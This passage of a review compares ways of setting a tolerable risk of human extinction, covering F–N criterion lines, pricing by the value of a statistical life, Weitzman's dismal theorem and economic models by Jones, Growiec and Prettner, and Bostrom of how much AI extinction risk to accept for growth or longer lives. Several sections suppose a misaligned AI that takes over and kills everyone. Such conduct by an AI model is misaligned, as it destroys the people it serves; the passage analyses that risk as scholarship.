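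If the regulator instead keeps the limit at 1/N for the pair, Evans and Høj's two systems exceed it when assessed together, with a ratio of 1.1, and an operator could pass by splitting one site into two. HSE makes this harder by assessing a "single major industrial activity" as a whole, for example all the chemical units that one company controls at one location. A hazard to the whole world has no such natural boundary. If 100 laboratories each met the limit for extinction, their total risk would be about 100 times the limit.

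Evans and Verlander would instead minimise the average harm from accidents, giving each possible death toll a "disutility", a number for how bad it is. Averages for separate hazards can be added, so the result does not depend on how anyone groups the hazards. This makes less difference for a single hazard that can only cause extinction, because only one point on the graph matters. If harm is also proportional to deaths, a cap on average harm is the same as a criterion line with a slope of 1. Their objection to criterion lines has more force for pandemics, which have many possible death tolls, and for deciding how several risky projects should share an allowance. To use average harm, somebody must still decide how bad extinction is compared with 1,000 deaths, whereas extending a line from 50 deaths implies a figure that nobody chose.

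### Criterion lines as screening tools

Defenders of criterion lines mostly accept that the lines have faults. In *Societal risk criteria*, the inspection company TÜV Rheinland calls them "undoubtedly helpful when used in context", because they clearly show how accident frequency relates to size, and a steep slope favours designs with less potential for large accidents. HSE says the method has proved helpful "in the absence of much else" if people use it sensibly.

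Regulators use F–N lines more to decide which hazards to examine closely than to ban anything. In its guidance, HSE told inspectors to use estimates of societal risk to judge how thorough an operator's analysis should be and how far the costs of a safety measure might exceed its benefits. HSE called the top region of its societal risk diagram "uncomfortably high", but its policy was not to enforce improvements on grounds of societal risk alone.

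The Dutch line is also a guide rather than a strict limit. A minister defined it in 1993 as a value for authorities to consider when they decide whether a development is acceptable. *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, from the Dutch public safety institute NIPV, explains that the Environment and Planning Act replaces the old test of societal risk with designated areas around a site where fire, explosion or toxic gas could endanger people. According to Provincie Zuid-Holland, the line may still serve as a reference under the new rules. It is meant to make authorities think about the risk and justify their decisions, and TU Delft notes that they must do so even when a hazard is below the line.

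This is a good answer to Evans and Verlander where a fuller assessment follows, because a site that a crude test wrongly flags is examined further, and one that it wrongly passes must still meet the other requirements. It is less helpful for extinction. A screen is useful if it separates the hazards that need attention from those that do not, but a limit of 1 in 800 billion per year would flag practically every hazard that could conceivably cause extinction. If the graph stopped at 10,000 deaths, the British line would allow an annual extinction risk of 1 in a million.

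### Proposals for AI and global catastrophe

Most companies that develop the most advanced AI models usually rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards, rather than limits of this kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this approach with that of safety-critical industries, which combine the severity of harm with its likelihood. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that limits on likelihood and harm have the most direct link to effects on society, but calls them "currently challenging to implement".

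*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends eventually defining risk tolerance as the product of probability and severity, and reports that no AI developer had explicitly set such a tolerance. If severity is measured in deaths, this definition gives a criterion line with a slope of 1.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) comes closer to an F–N limit. It includes an illustrative F–N diagram, but the axis stops at 10,000 deaths. Extending the axis would require limits for higher death tolls, and regulators do not agree on limits even for industrial accidents. TÜV Rheinland describes the variation in their criteria as especially wide. At 1,000 deaths, the British line allows a frequency 10,000 times higher than the Dutch one.

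The LessWrong forum post *upper bounds on tolerable risk* compares the risk of extinction from AI with American guidelines for dams and Dutch standards for floods. It argues that the tolerable risk of everyone dying should be considerably lower than that of a skyscraper collapsing, but it does not extend the F–N lines to produce a figure for extinction.

Kent's argument about particle colliders is the nearest precedent for extending F–N limits to everyone, though it does not use an F–N graph. Kent's premise that N deaths are at least N times as bad as one implies a slope of at least 1, and Kent applied it to 6 billion deaths, about the world's population at the time. For the risk to be negligible, Kent required expected deaths to be "considerably smaller than one". On a line with a slope of 1, expected deaths from an extinction-only hazard at its limit equal k, so k would have to be well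 below 1. The British value of 0.01 would probably be low enough.

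## Pricing extinction with the value of a statistical life

Any comparison of costs and benefits needs a price for the harm, and when the harm is death, governments use the value of a statistical life (VSL). VSL is a rate for small changes in risk, so the obvious way to price extinction, multiplying VSL by the number of people alive, gives a figure far larger than humanity could pay.

### From a small payment to a price per life

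A VSL of $10 million means, for example, that 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying. It doesn't measure what any of them would pay to escape certain death, and none of them needs to have $10 million.

Economists estimate what people would pay to reduce their risk of death by surveying them or observing their behavior. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley give examples of the second method, such as looking at spending on smoke alarms and the extra pay for dangerous jobs. American agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main estimate of the value of a statistical life for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

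Valuing each of 8 billion lives at $10 million gives a total of $80 quadrillion, which is more than 600 years of world output at roughly $120 trillion a year. The total is this high partly because it applies an American figure to everyone. But Americans could not pay this price for their own lives either, since $10 million is about 116 times yearly output per person in the United States.

A simple model shows where the multiplication goes wrong. It comes from the economist Martin Weitzman, who used it for another purpose in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Take a year's normal consumption as 1, and let the value of being alive with consumption C be 101 − 1/C, where death has a value of 0. This corresponds to a risk aversion coefficient of 2. At normal consumption, being alive is worth 100 and a little extra consumption is worth 1 per unit,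 so the VSL is 100 years' consumption. To remove a probability q of death, the person would give up a share P of the year's consumption, where

101 − 1/(1 − P) = 100(1 − q).

The solution is P = 100q/(1 + 100q).

| Risk of death removed | VSL times the risk | What the person would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% of a year's consumption | 0.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 50% |
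| 1 in 10 | 1,000% | 91% |
| Certain death | 10,000% | 99% |

The two columns are nearly equal for small risks but differ by a factor of about 100 for certain death. Someone who could borrow or draw on savings might pay more than a year's consumption, but lifetime wealth would still limit the amount.

In the same model, by contrast, the person would not accept a risk of death above 1 in 101 for any sum of money, because extra consumption can never raise the value of being alive above 101. Multiplying a 1 in 101 risk by the VSL would put the compensation needed at about one year's consumption.

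### Poorer and smaller populations

This method prices extinction at VSL times population, so the price is lower when fewer people are alive, as with the extended criterion lines. The price is also lower when people have less money to spend on safety.

The effect is most perverse after a disaster. Suppose a war leaves 80 million people alive with a tenth of today's incomes. If VSL falls in proportion to income, the price of extinction drops by a factor of 1,000, from $80 quadrillion to $80 trillion. In Weitzman's model it falls faster, since someone with a tenth of normal consumption has less than a hundredth of the normal VSL. Yet only these survivors could rebuild. VSL correctly reflects how little protection they could afford, but it is a poor measure of what would be lost if they died.

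### Where the tool still works

VSL remains useful for extinction risk when a measure changes each person's risk only slightly. At a VSL of $10 million, cutting the probability of extinction by 1 in a million is worth $10 to each person. Even if everyone in the world had this VSL, the total would be $80 billion, less than 0.1% of world output. The calculation holds for an event as severe as extinction because each person is buying a small improvement in their own chance of survival. This value leaves out any extra harm from everyone dying together, and anyone who thinks that harm matters would need to add it separately.

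It becomes unreliable when the change in risk approaches 1 in 100, which is roughly the size that some economists consider for AI.

### Jones on spending to reduce AI risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts by multiplying the VSL by the risk of death. At a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than annual output per person (about $85,000). The payment would protect all of a person's remaining years, perhaps 40 or more, so it need not come out of one year's income. If people face this risk once in the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk.

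Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP. He concedes that 4% was not necessarily the right amount, but the comparison shows that people have accepted economic losses on this scale to avoid deaths.

His model replaces the multiplication with a choice. A typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-off extinction risk, which comes due at the end of a period of several years. Spending should rise until the last dollar of lost consumption hurts exactly as much as the extra chance of survival helps. Jones rearranges this condition as

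s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here s is the share of income spent on safety and δ is the extinction risk. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and V is the value of future life, measured in years of present consumption. With deliberately low values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend about 1.8% of income on safety.

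For a fuller answer, Jones assumes that some of the risk cannot be removed at any price and that each further dollar removes less of the rest. In the baseline case, Jones assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%.

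These inputs are very uncertain, so Jones ran 10 million Monte Carlo simulations, drawing each input from a uniform distribution.

| Assumption | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of that removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
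| Years until the risk comes due | 10 | 5–20 |

The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year across the runs. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. Excluding the zeros, the average was about 12%.

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar would reduce risk too little to be worth spending. In Jones's approximation, this happens if the product of three numbers is less than 1: the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3, and optimal spending in the model would be zero.

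All these figures exclude future generations. If people also value one future population the size of today's, the average share rises to 18.4%. It is 20.7% if future generations are still excluded but the initial risk can be as high as 10%.

The 8.1% estimate is only as reliable as the ranges assumed for its inputs. The most doubtful input is the effectiveness of spending, because nobody has measured how much extinction risk a given sum would remove, and Jones leaves open which measures would work. His evidence better supports the weaker conclusion that present spending is too low. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

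### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion by pricing a list of specific measures. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Relying mostly on Toby Ord's estimates, they put the combined risk at 17% or more over a century, or about 1.85% per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill more than half of the world's population, which is under 9 billion, so an American's chance of dying in one in the next decade is about 1%. That is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

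Their measures include prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the package to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

1. If a catastrophe kills at least five-ninths of humanity, the package cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
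2. Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 American lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, a discount rate of 7% reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the package would pass a cost-benefit test even if only the benefits to them were counted. With a VSL of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

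The weak point is the estimate of 0.1 points. They defend it by imagining many worlds that fit the present evidence and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This judgement can't be checked against any record of past catastrophes. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so the conclusion would still hold if the estimate were too high by a third.

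Their case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it does not depend on an unprecedented event. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. A measure that cut the yearly risk of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect these measures to cost.

The result also depends on the population of the country paying. A country of 10 million people with the same VSL would gain only about $20 billion from the same reduction in risk, so it would have no reason to pay $400 billion by itself. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share the cost of measures that are too expensive for any one of them. They also accept that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not justify every measure that reduces existential risk. Refuges to help civilisation recover, for example, would do little for most people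 now alive.

### Spending on a risk and tolerating it

Even when society should spend heavily to reduce a risk, the remaining risk may not be tolerable. In Jones's baseline case, the best policy leaves an extinction risk of 0.67% over ten years. This averages about 1 in 1,500 a year, nearly seven times HSE's upper limit for a member of the public. Spending stops there because reducing the risk further would cost more than it is worth to the people paying for it.

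The best spending is zero in some runs because the risk is negligible, and in others because spending would do almost nothing to reduce a risk that may be close to 2%. A regulator who could forbid the activity would want to treat these two cases in opposite ways. Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. He calls this a complement to his 2024 paper's question of how much extinction risk to accept in return for faster growth.

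### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, starts from a stated probability of catastrophe. Weitzman asked what happens when the probabilities of the worst outcomes are poorly known. His example was climate change, but the mathematics applies to any threat with no clear upper limit on the damage.

Suppose that the growth of consumption over the next two centuries, measured on a logarithmic scale, follows a bell curve. If economists know the curve's width, extreme losses are so improbable that they add little to the expected harm. In practice, they must estimate the width from limited evidence. Allowing for errors in that estimate gives the curve a fat tail, meaning that the probability of a loss falls more slowly than exponentially as the size of the loss increases. More evidence thins the tail, but no finite amount removes it.

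An extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable as people lose more. With a risk aversion coefficient of 2, it is worth 100 times as much after a 90% loss as it is today, and 10,000 times as much after a 99% loss. If the 99% loss is a tenth as likely as the 90% loss, it contributes ten times as much to the average value of an extra unit. If a 99.9% loss is a tenth as likely again, it contributes ten times as much as the 99% loss. In Weitzman's model, the probabilities eventually fall even more slowly than this.

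The sum therefore has no finite value. Strictly, the infinite quantity is expected marginal utility, the value today of one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption. Expected loss is also infinite if the coefficient is above 1. Taken literally, the result implies that society should give up almost everything to reduce the danger slightly.

Weitzman gets a finite answer by capping the harm. He sets a minimum level of consumption, below which society counts as dead, and derives it from a "VSL-like parameter", the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower probability that civilisation ends. If the parameter is 100 years' consumption, the minimum is about 1% of present consumption. Raising the parameter to 1,000 years' consumption lowers the minimum to about 0.1% and makes the greatest possible value of an extra unit of consumption about a hundred times higher. Formally, the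 theorem is that expected marginal utility grows without limit as the parameter does.

Weitzman calls the parameter "presumably very big" and suggests that an ordinary VSL may be much too small. The parameter is also much harder to measure than an ordinary VSL. Economists can use wages to estimate how much extra pay workers require to accept small risks to themselves, but they have no market from which to estimate what people would pay to protect civilisation.

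### Replies to Weitzman

Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that harm can grow without limit. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, imagines an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumptions, which set no limit on harm, humanity should pay even if the probability of impact were 1 in 10²⁰ or far smaller. Nordhaus thinks it is more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, just as VSL puts a finite price on avoiding a death.

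Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, proposes capping marginal utility at the VSL or at some multiple of it, perhaps a large one to allow for the loss of future generations. Expected marginal utility is then finite even with a fat tail. Pindyck compares two distributions of global warming, one fat-tailed and one thin-tailed, which both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. Depending on the cap, the thin-tailed one can justify more spending. His formulas, with a risk aversion coefficient of 2, give these values, where 1 is the value of an extra unit of consumption today:

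| Loss of consumption at which the cap applies | Expected marginal utility, fat tail | Expected marginal utility, thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| 99% | 62.6 | 13.0 |
| 99.9% | 298 | 13.0 |

Pindyck is right that a cap on losses removes the infinity. But the table also supports Weitzman's answer, from the 2009 paper, that the result then depends on a cap nobody knows how to set. Moving the cap from a 90% loss to a 99.9% loss multiplies the result by 25 if the tail is fat, though the choice hardly matters if it is thin. Weitzman (2011) later said he was more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

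Nordhaus also doubts that the tail is fat enough. He examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and measured how quickly larger falls became rarer. He calculates that, with a typical value for that rate, expected marginal utility would be infinite only if the risk aversion coefficient were at least 4, which he considers too high. But his fattest-tailed estimates would lower the threshold to about 3.3, and Pindyck reports that economists use values from 1.5 to 4. The data are also weak evidence about a global collapse, because the countries could still trade with the rest of the world and receive its aid. Nordhaus still thinks some extreme events deserve attention, including asteroids and "robotic enslavement".

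Another objection is that an infinite expected loss does not determine which policy to choose. Nordhaus points out that if no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect the choice of policy, however terrible they are. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, accepts a related point: even if the first unit of consumption saved for the future is infinitely valuable, the best amount to save can be far less than everything. But that proof assumes that the savings will certainly reach the future. When Millner lets spending change only the probabilities of different outcomes, the infinity can return at every level of spending.

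Pindyck points out that even when every figure is finite, the amounts society would pay to avert separate catastrophes can add up to more than it has. If it would pay 10% of GDP to avert one catastrophe considered alone, it cannot pay that for each of twelve, because the total would be 120% of GDP. Pindyck and Martin (2017), in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, therefore argue that decisions about separate catastrophes depend on one another and that simple cost-benefit analysis breaks down. The same problem applies to Jones's 8.1%, which is a budget for AI alone.

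Millner finds only one of the criticisms convincing, the one about unlimited harm. A different utility function makes the result finite, but someone must still decide how bad a catastrophe is for society as a whole. Surveys of what individuals would pay may not settle this. Millner shows that even if every person regards catastrophe as finitely bad, a standard way of combining their preferences can make it infinitely bad for society, because the most risk-averse people dominate the total, however few they are.

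Millner also objects that these models leave out changes in population. They implicitly use average welfare as the measure of how well a society is doing, so they can represent a catastrophe that leaves everyone desperately poor, but not one that kills most people and leaves the survivors as well off as before. He prefers critical-level utilitarianism, which subtracts a fixed threshold from each person's welfare and adds up the results. Under that rule, population size affects the total, and catastrophic risks have less weight than in Weitzman's model.

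## Economic models of how much extinction risk to accept for growth and longer lives

Jones's estimates of safety spending assume that AI will be developed. Other economic models cover the decision whether to develop a technology at all, when it might kill everyone but would otherwise make people much richer or longer-lived. In these models, the highest risk worth taking ranges from about 1 in 87,000 to 97%, depending mostly on a few assumptions about what the benefits are worth.

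### The break-even method

The models share one calculation. Let W₀ be the value of the future without the technology and W₁ its value with the technology if all goes well. Extinction has a value of zero. If the technology kills everyone with probability p, the gamble is worth (1 − p) × W₁. Setting this equal to W₀ gives the break-even risk:

p* = 1 − W₀/W₁.

If success would make the future 25% more valuable, for example, the break-even risk is 20%.

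The formula compares the gain from success with the whole value of being alive. A modeller therefore has to decide how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and how much an ordinary year of life is worth.

### Ten per cent growth against a chance that everyone dies

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, considers an AI that raises growth in consumption per person from 2% to 10% a year. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times yearly consumption. These figures come from the working-paper version, Jones (2023).

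The break-even risk is easy to work out by hand when the risk aversion coefficient is 2. If today's consumption is 1 and a year with consumption c is worth 7 − 1/c, then a year today is worth 6 and no year can be worth more than 7. The calculation discounts future years at 2% a year, 1% for impatience and 1% for the chance of dying.

1. A constant 7 a year, discounted at 2%, is worth 7/0.02 = 350.
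2. Without AI, the 1/c that people fall short of the maximum shrinks by 2% a year through growth and another 2% through discounting. It adds up to 1/0.04 = 25, so W₀ is 325.
3. With AI, the shortfall shrinks by 10% and 2% a year. It adds up to 1/0.12, or about 8.3, so W₁ is about 341.7.
4. The break-even risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

This figure is so low because of the maximum of 7. Ordinary growth provides 325 of the 350 available. Even a "singularity", in which consumption becomes infinite at once, could add only the remaining 25, so the break-even risk would be 7.1%.

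Logarithmic utility, which corresponds to a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 1, has no maximum. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility however rich people already are, so fast growth can justify much larger risks.

| Risk aversion coefficient | Break-even risk, 10% growth | Break-even risk, infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% |
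| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

At a coefficient of 1 or below, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature uses coefficients above 1. In slides from 2025, Jones sums up the published article's limit as "2% or less" for coefficients of 2 or 3, but in the working paper the limit is that low only at 3.

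The slides also give 33% as the risk that someone with logarithmic utility would take. This matches the result of a simpler model in the working paper, in which a planner who maximises everyone's welfare chooses how long to run an AI that brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction each year. Another year is worth it as long as 10% more consumption outweighs a 1% chance of extinction, so the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. With logarithmic utility, the planner stops only after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the cumulative risk has reached 33%. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a cumulative risk of 4%.

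A total risk of one in three is therefore optimal at an assumed annual risk of 1%, but at 2% the planner never switches the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. Jones calls both annual risks "completely made up".

Poorer people would accept more risk because they have more to gain. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 and a 2% annual risk of extinction, a person with average American consumption would not run the AI at all, but someone with half that consumption would run it for over five years, at a cumulative risk of about 10%.

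### Growiec and Prettner's much lower figures

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with the growth that might follow if AI took over the main economic decisions. If growth rises to 30%, the discount rate is 3% and a misaligned AI would kill everyone immediately, the break-even risk is 45% for a coefficient of 1, 0.28% for 1.5 and 0.001% for 2. (One sentence in the paper gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but the table has a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

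At a coefficient of 2, this is over 4,000 times lower than Jones's figure, although the AI brings growth three times as fast. The difference comes from the value of an ordinary year of life. A maximum on utility can't explain it, because both models have one.

Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence minimum, at which life is no better than death. Their published results are consistent with a starting consumption of 47,000, which looks like a yearly sum in dollars. If so, the subsistence minimum in their model is one dollar a year. With a coefficient of 2, people today would already have 99.998% of the greatest possible utility, so growth could add almost nothing.

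The table shows the results if a year of life is instead worth six times yearly consumption, as in Jones's model, with everything else unchanged.

| Risk aversion coefficient | Growiec and Prettner's break-even risk | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Break-even risk if that value is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

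The tolerable extinction risk still falls sharply as risk aversion rises. But Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that "almost no extinction risk can be tolerated" when risk aversion is 1.5 or 2 depends on a value of life far above any that economists infer from people's choices about small risks.

With a coefficient of 1.5 and a 3% annual discount rate, the planner refuses an immediate extinction risk of 0.3% but would accept certain extinction 196 years after the takeover. At that discount rate, everything that happens after 196 years carries only 0.28% of the total weight, so losing all of it is as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now. If accepting certain extinction in 196 years seems absurd, that is a reason to doubt the model's result for immediate risk too.

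### Longer lives instead of higher consumption

AI might also reduce deaths from disease. Jones supposes that it cuts yearly mortality from 1% to 0.5%, which extends life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Together with 10% growth, this raises the break-even risk from 4.9% to 29% for a coefficient of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% for a coefficient of 3.

Nearly all of the increase comes from the extra years. If future years are discounted by 1% a year for impatience, a life with a 1% yearly risk of death is worth 50 discounted years, and one with a 0.5% risk is worth about 67. The break-even risk for halving the risk of death alone is therefore 1 − 50/67, or 25%. Jones describes longer lives and extinction risk as "in the same units". Utility flattens as consumption rises, but in this model twice as many equally good years are twice as valuable before discounting.

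Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this reasoning much further. He counts only people now alive and sets consumption aside. The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would lead to medicine that kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Average remaining life would then be about 1/0.0007, or 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as

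(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 97.1%.

The figure is so high because the assumed prize is 35 times what people already have. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Discounting also matters a great deal. At 3% a year, 40 expected years are worth about 18 and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the prize is less than twice what people have. Bostrom's formulas give these break-even risks for a choice between launching now and never launching:

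| How life-years count | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| All equally | 97% |
| Discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| Discounted at 3%, with life after launch twice as good | 72% |
| The same, with diminishing returns to extra life | 61% |

The last row uses a coefficient of 0.26, which Bostrom takes from studies of how people value length of life. This coefficient applies to years of life, so it is not comparable with Jones's values of 2 or 3, which apply to consumption.

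### Launching later

Besides launching superintelligence now or never launching it, developers could wait while researchers make it safer. But some people would die during the delay, before they could benefit. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year and life-years count equally, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best delay at 9.4 years when the starting risk is 50%, and about eight months when it is 20%. At 5%, launching at once is best.

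Bostrom's formula implies that, at this pace of research, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to about 19%, however high it was at first. Another year of research would then cut the risk by about two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and launching at once would have had about a four in five chance of saving them, so the gain and loss cancel out. If research halved the risk every year, the threshold would be about 3%. If it cut the risk by only 1% a year, the threshold would be about 69%.

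A more elaborate version assumes that safety research goes fastest just after a deployable system exists, when researchers can study the system itself. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment. In another version, the planner learns from safety tests how dangerous the system is, and launches sooner if it passes.

On the simple model's assumptions, a launch with a risk below 97% would lengthen the average life of people now living. Bostrom denies that this shows a 97% risk to be acceptable, and adds that the whole analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

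### Criticism of Bostrom's calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey, the tactic of making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He thinks Bostrom can use the paper to argue for speed and, if criticized, reply that he only worked out what one ethical view implies. Bostrom does state his restrictions early, and the title refers to "existing people". But he also sums up the practical upshot as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which is advice, and the calculation doesn't show that this advice would still hold if future generations counted.

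Häggström also objects that the calculation replaces people's preferences with a measure of their well-being. Bostrom considers people's concern for others, but concludes that concern for children and grandchildren, who could wait longer, roughly cancels out concern for parents and grandparents, who could not. This leaves out the desire for humanity to continue after one's own death. Häggström predicts that if most people were asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, they would dismiss the question rather than name even 1%. He cites no survey, and Bostrom has no direct evidence that people would accept the gamble.

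Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, but his paper does not discuss consent. A surgical patient can refuse, and risks only their own life. Häggström would require informed consent from "a solid majority of the world's population", since demanding it from everyone would amount to a ban.

Another objection is that the simple model doesn't distinguish a risk of extinction from the death of part of the population. Bostrom notes that its probability could equally stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The model would therefore also favour killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would defend. Yet a 97% chance of extinction seems worse in one respect, since the surviving 3% could have descendants and extinction would leave none. Bostrom has replied that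 deliberately killing a random group may be wrong in ways that allowing a technology to proceed is not, and that it would also produce very unequal outcomes. These are reasons to reject the killing, but they don't show that the model weighs extinction correctly. Jones acknowledges that his model also treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies.

### One planner for everyone

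All three models compare the options as a single planner would, but people differ in what they stand to gain and lose. If superintelligence added 20 years to every life, Bostrom's method would give a break-even risk of 67% for someone with 10 years left to live and 22% for someone with 70, so any single limit would be too strict for some people and too lax for others.

The people who decide how much risk to accept may not be typical. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from a Stanford economics institute, Jones suggests that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or company heads to make the choice, perhaps under pressure from rivals, and think these decision-makers' public conduct suggests exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. In their model, someone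 with an aversion coefficient of 1 would accept a 45% risk, while someone with a coefficient of 2 would refuse a risk of 1 in 50,000.

The break-even formula compares building the technology with a future in which nobody builds it, but a developer who expects a rival to go ahead cannot choose that future. As with F–N limits, several projects could also each stay within the break-even risk but together far exceed it, even though the world would gain the benefits only once.

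Bostrom accepts that nobody has full control over timing. He lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work into secret military programmes or becoming a permanent ban. These are reasons to doubt that a planner's ideal delay is achievable, but they don't raise the level of risk that people should accept.

### No other way to get the benefits

The break-even risk also depends on what would happen without the dangerous AI. Jones's 29% assumes that mortality never falls unless people deploy it. If ordinary medicine would halve mortality anyway, the same equations give a break-even risk of 4.3%, because the AI then adds only faster growth. If a perfectly safe version of the AI would arrive in 20 years with the same benefits, the break-even risk for deploying the dangerous one today would be about 10%.

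Growiec and Prettner defend this assumption for growth. They argue that explosive growth requires an AI takeover because human decision-making would otherwise slow the economy down. Even if they are right, medical progress may not need a takeover. Bostrom finds that a sharp fall in mortality before deployment would lengthen the best delay, and would lengthen it greatly if the discount rate is low. He suggests that if people knew age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching, when the risk would be minimal and most people now alive could still expect to benefit. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so his main results cannot show how much people would give up by waiting for one.

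Jones mentions that delay may be best while the risk can still fall, but he does not model this. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds growth without AI and the option of a pause. An error in the original code, corrected in August 2025, hid some cases in which a pause was best.

### Preferences about consumption used for extinction

Economists estimate risk aversion coefficients largely from ordinary economic behaviour, such as how people spread their spending over time. They then use the same coefficients to model how much extinction risk is worth taking. Growiec and Prettner call this "uncharted territory", because it isn't obvious that someone who likes steady consumption is also cautious about human extinction.

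They also accept that people may be more averse to extinction than to their own deaths, and suggest allowing for this with a higher discount rate. That could work for a danger spread evenly over time, but it fails for an immediate one because a higher rate makes more risk tolerable. With a coefficient of 1.5 and 30% growth, raising the discount rate from 0.2% to 3% increases the tolerable risk from 0.08% to 0.28%.

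Bostrom's measure has a similar weakness. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once, yet if all life-years count equally, accepting the flip is exactly as good as declining it. With his coefficient of 0.26 and no discounting, a person would still accept a 40% chance of dying immediately to double their lifespan.

A count of life-years also leaves out what people may lose while still alive. Bostrom notes that, on his assumptions, the tolerable probability of creating a misaligned superintelligence could plausibly be as high as 100%, because humans might survive it.

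## Counting future generations

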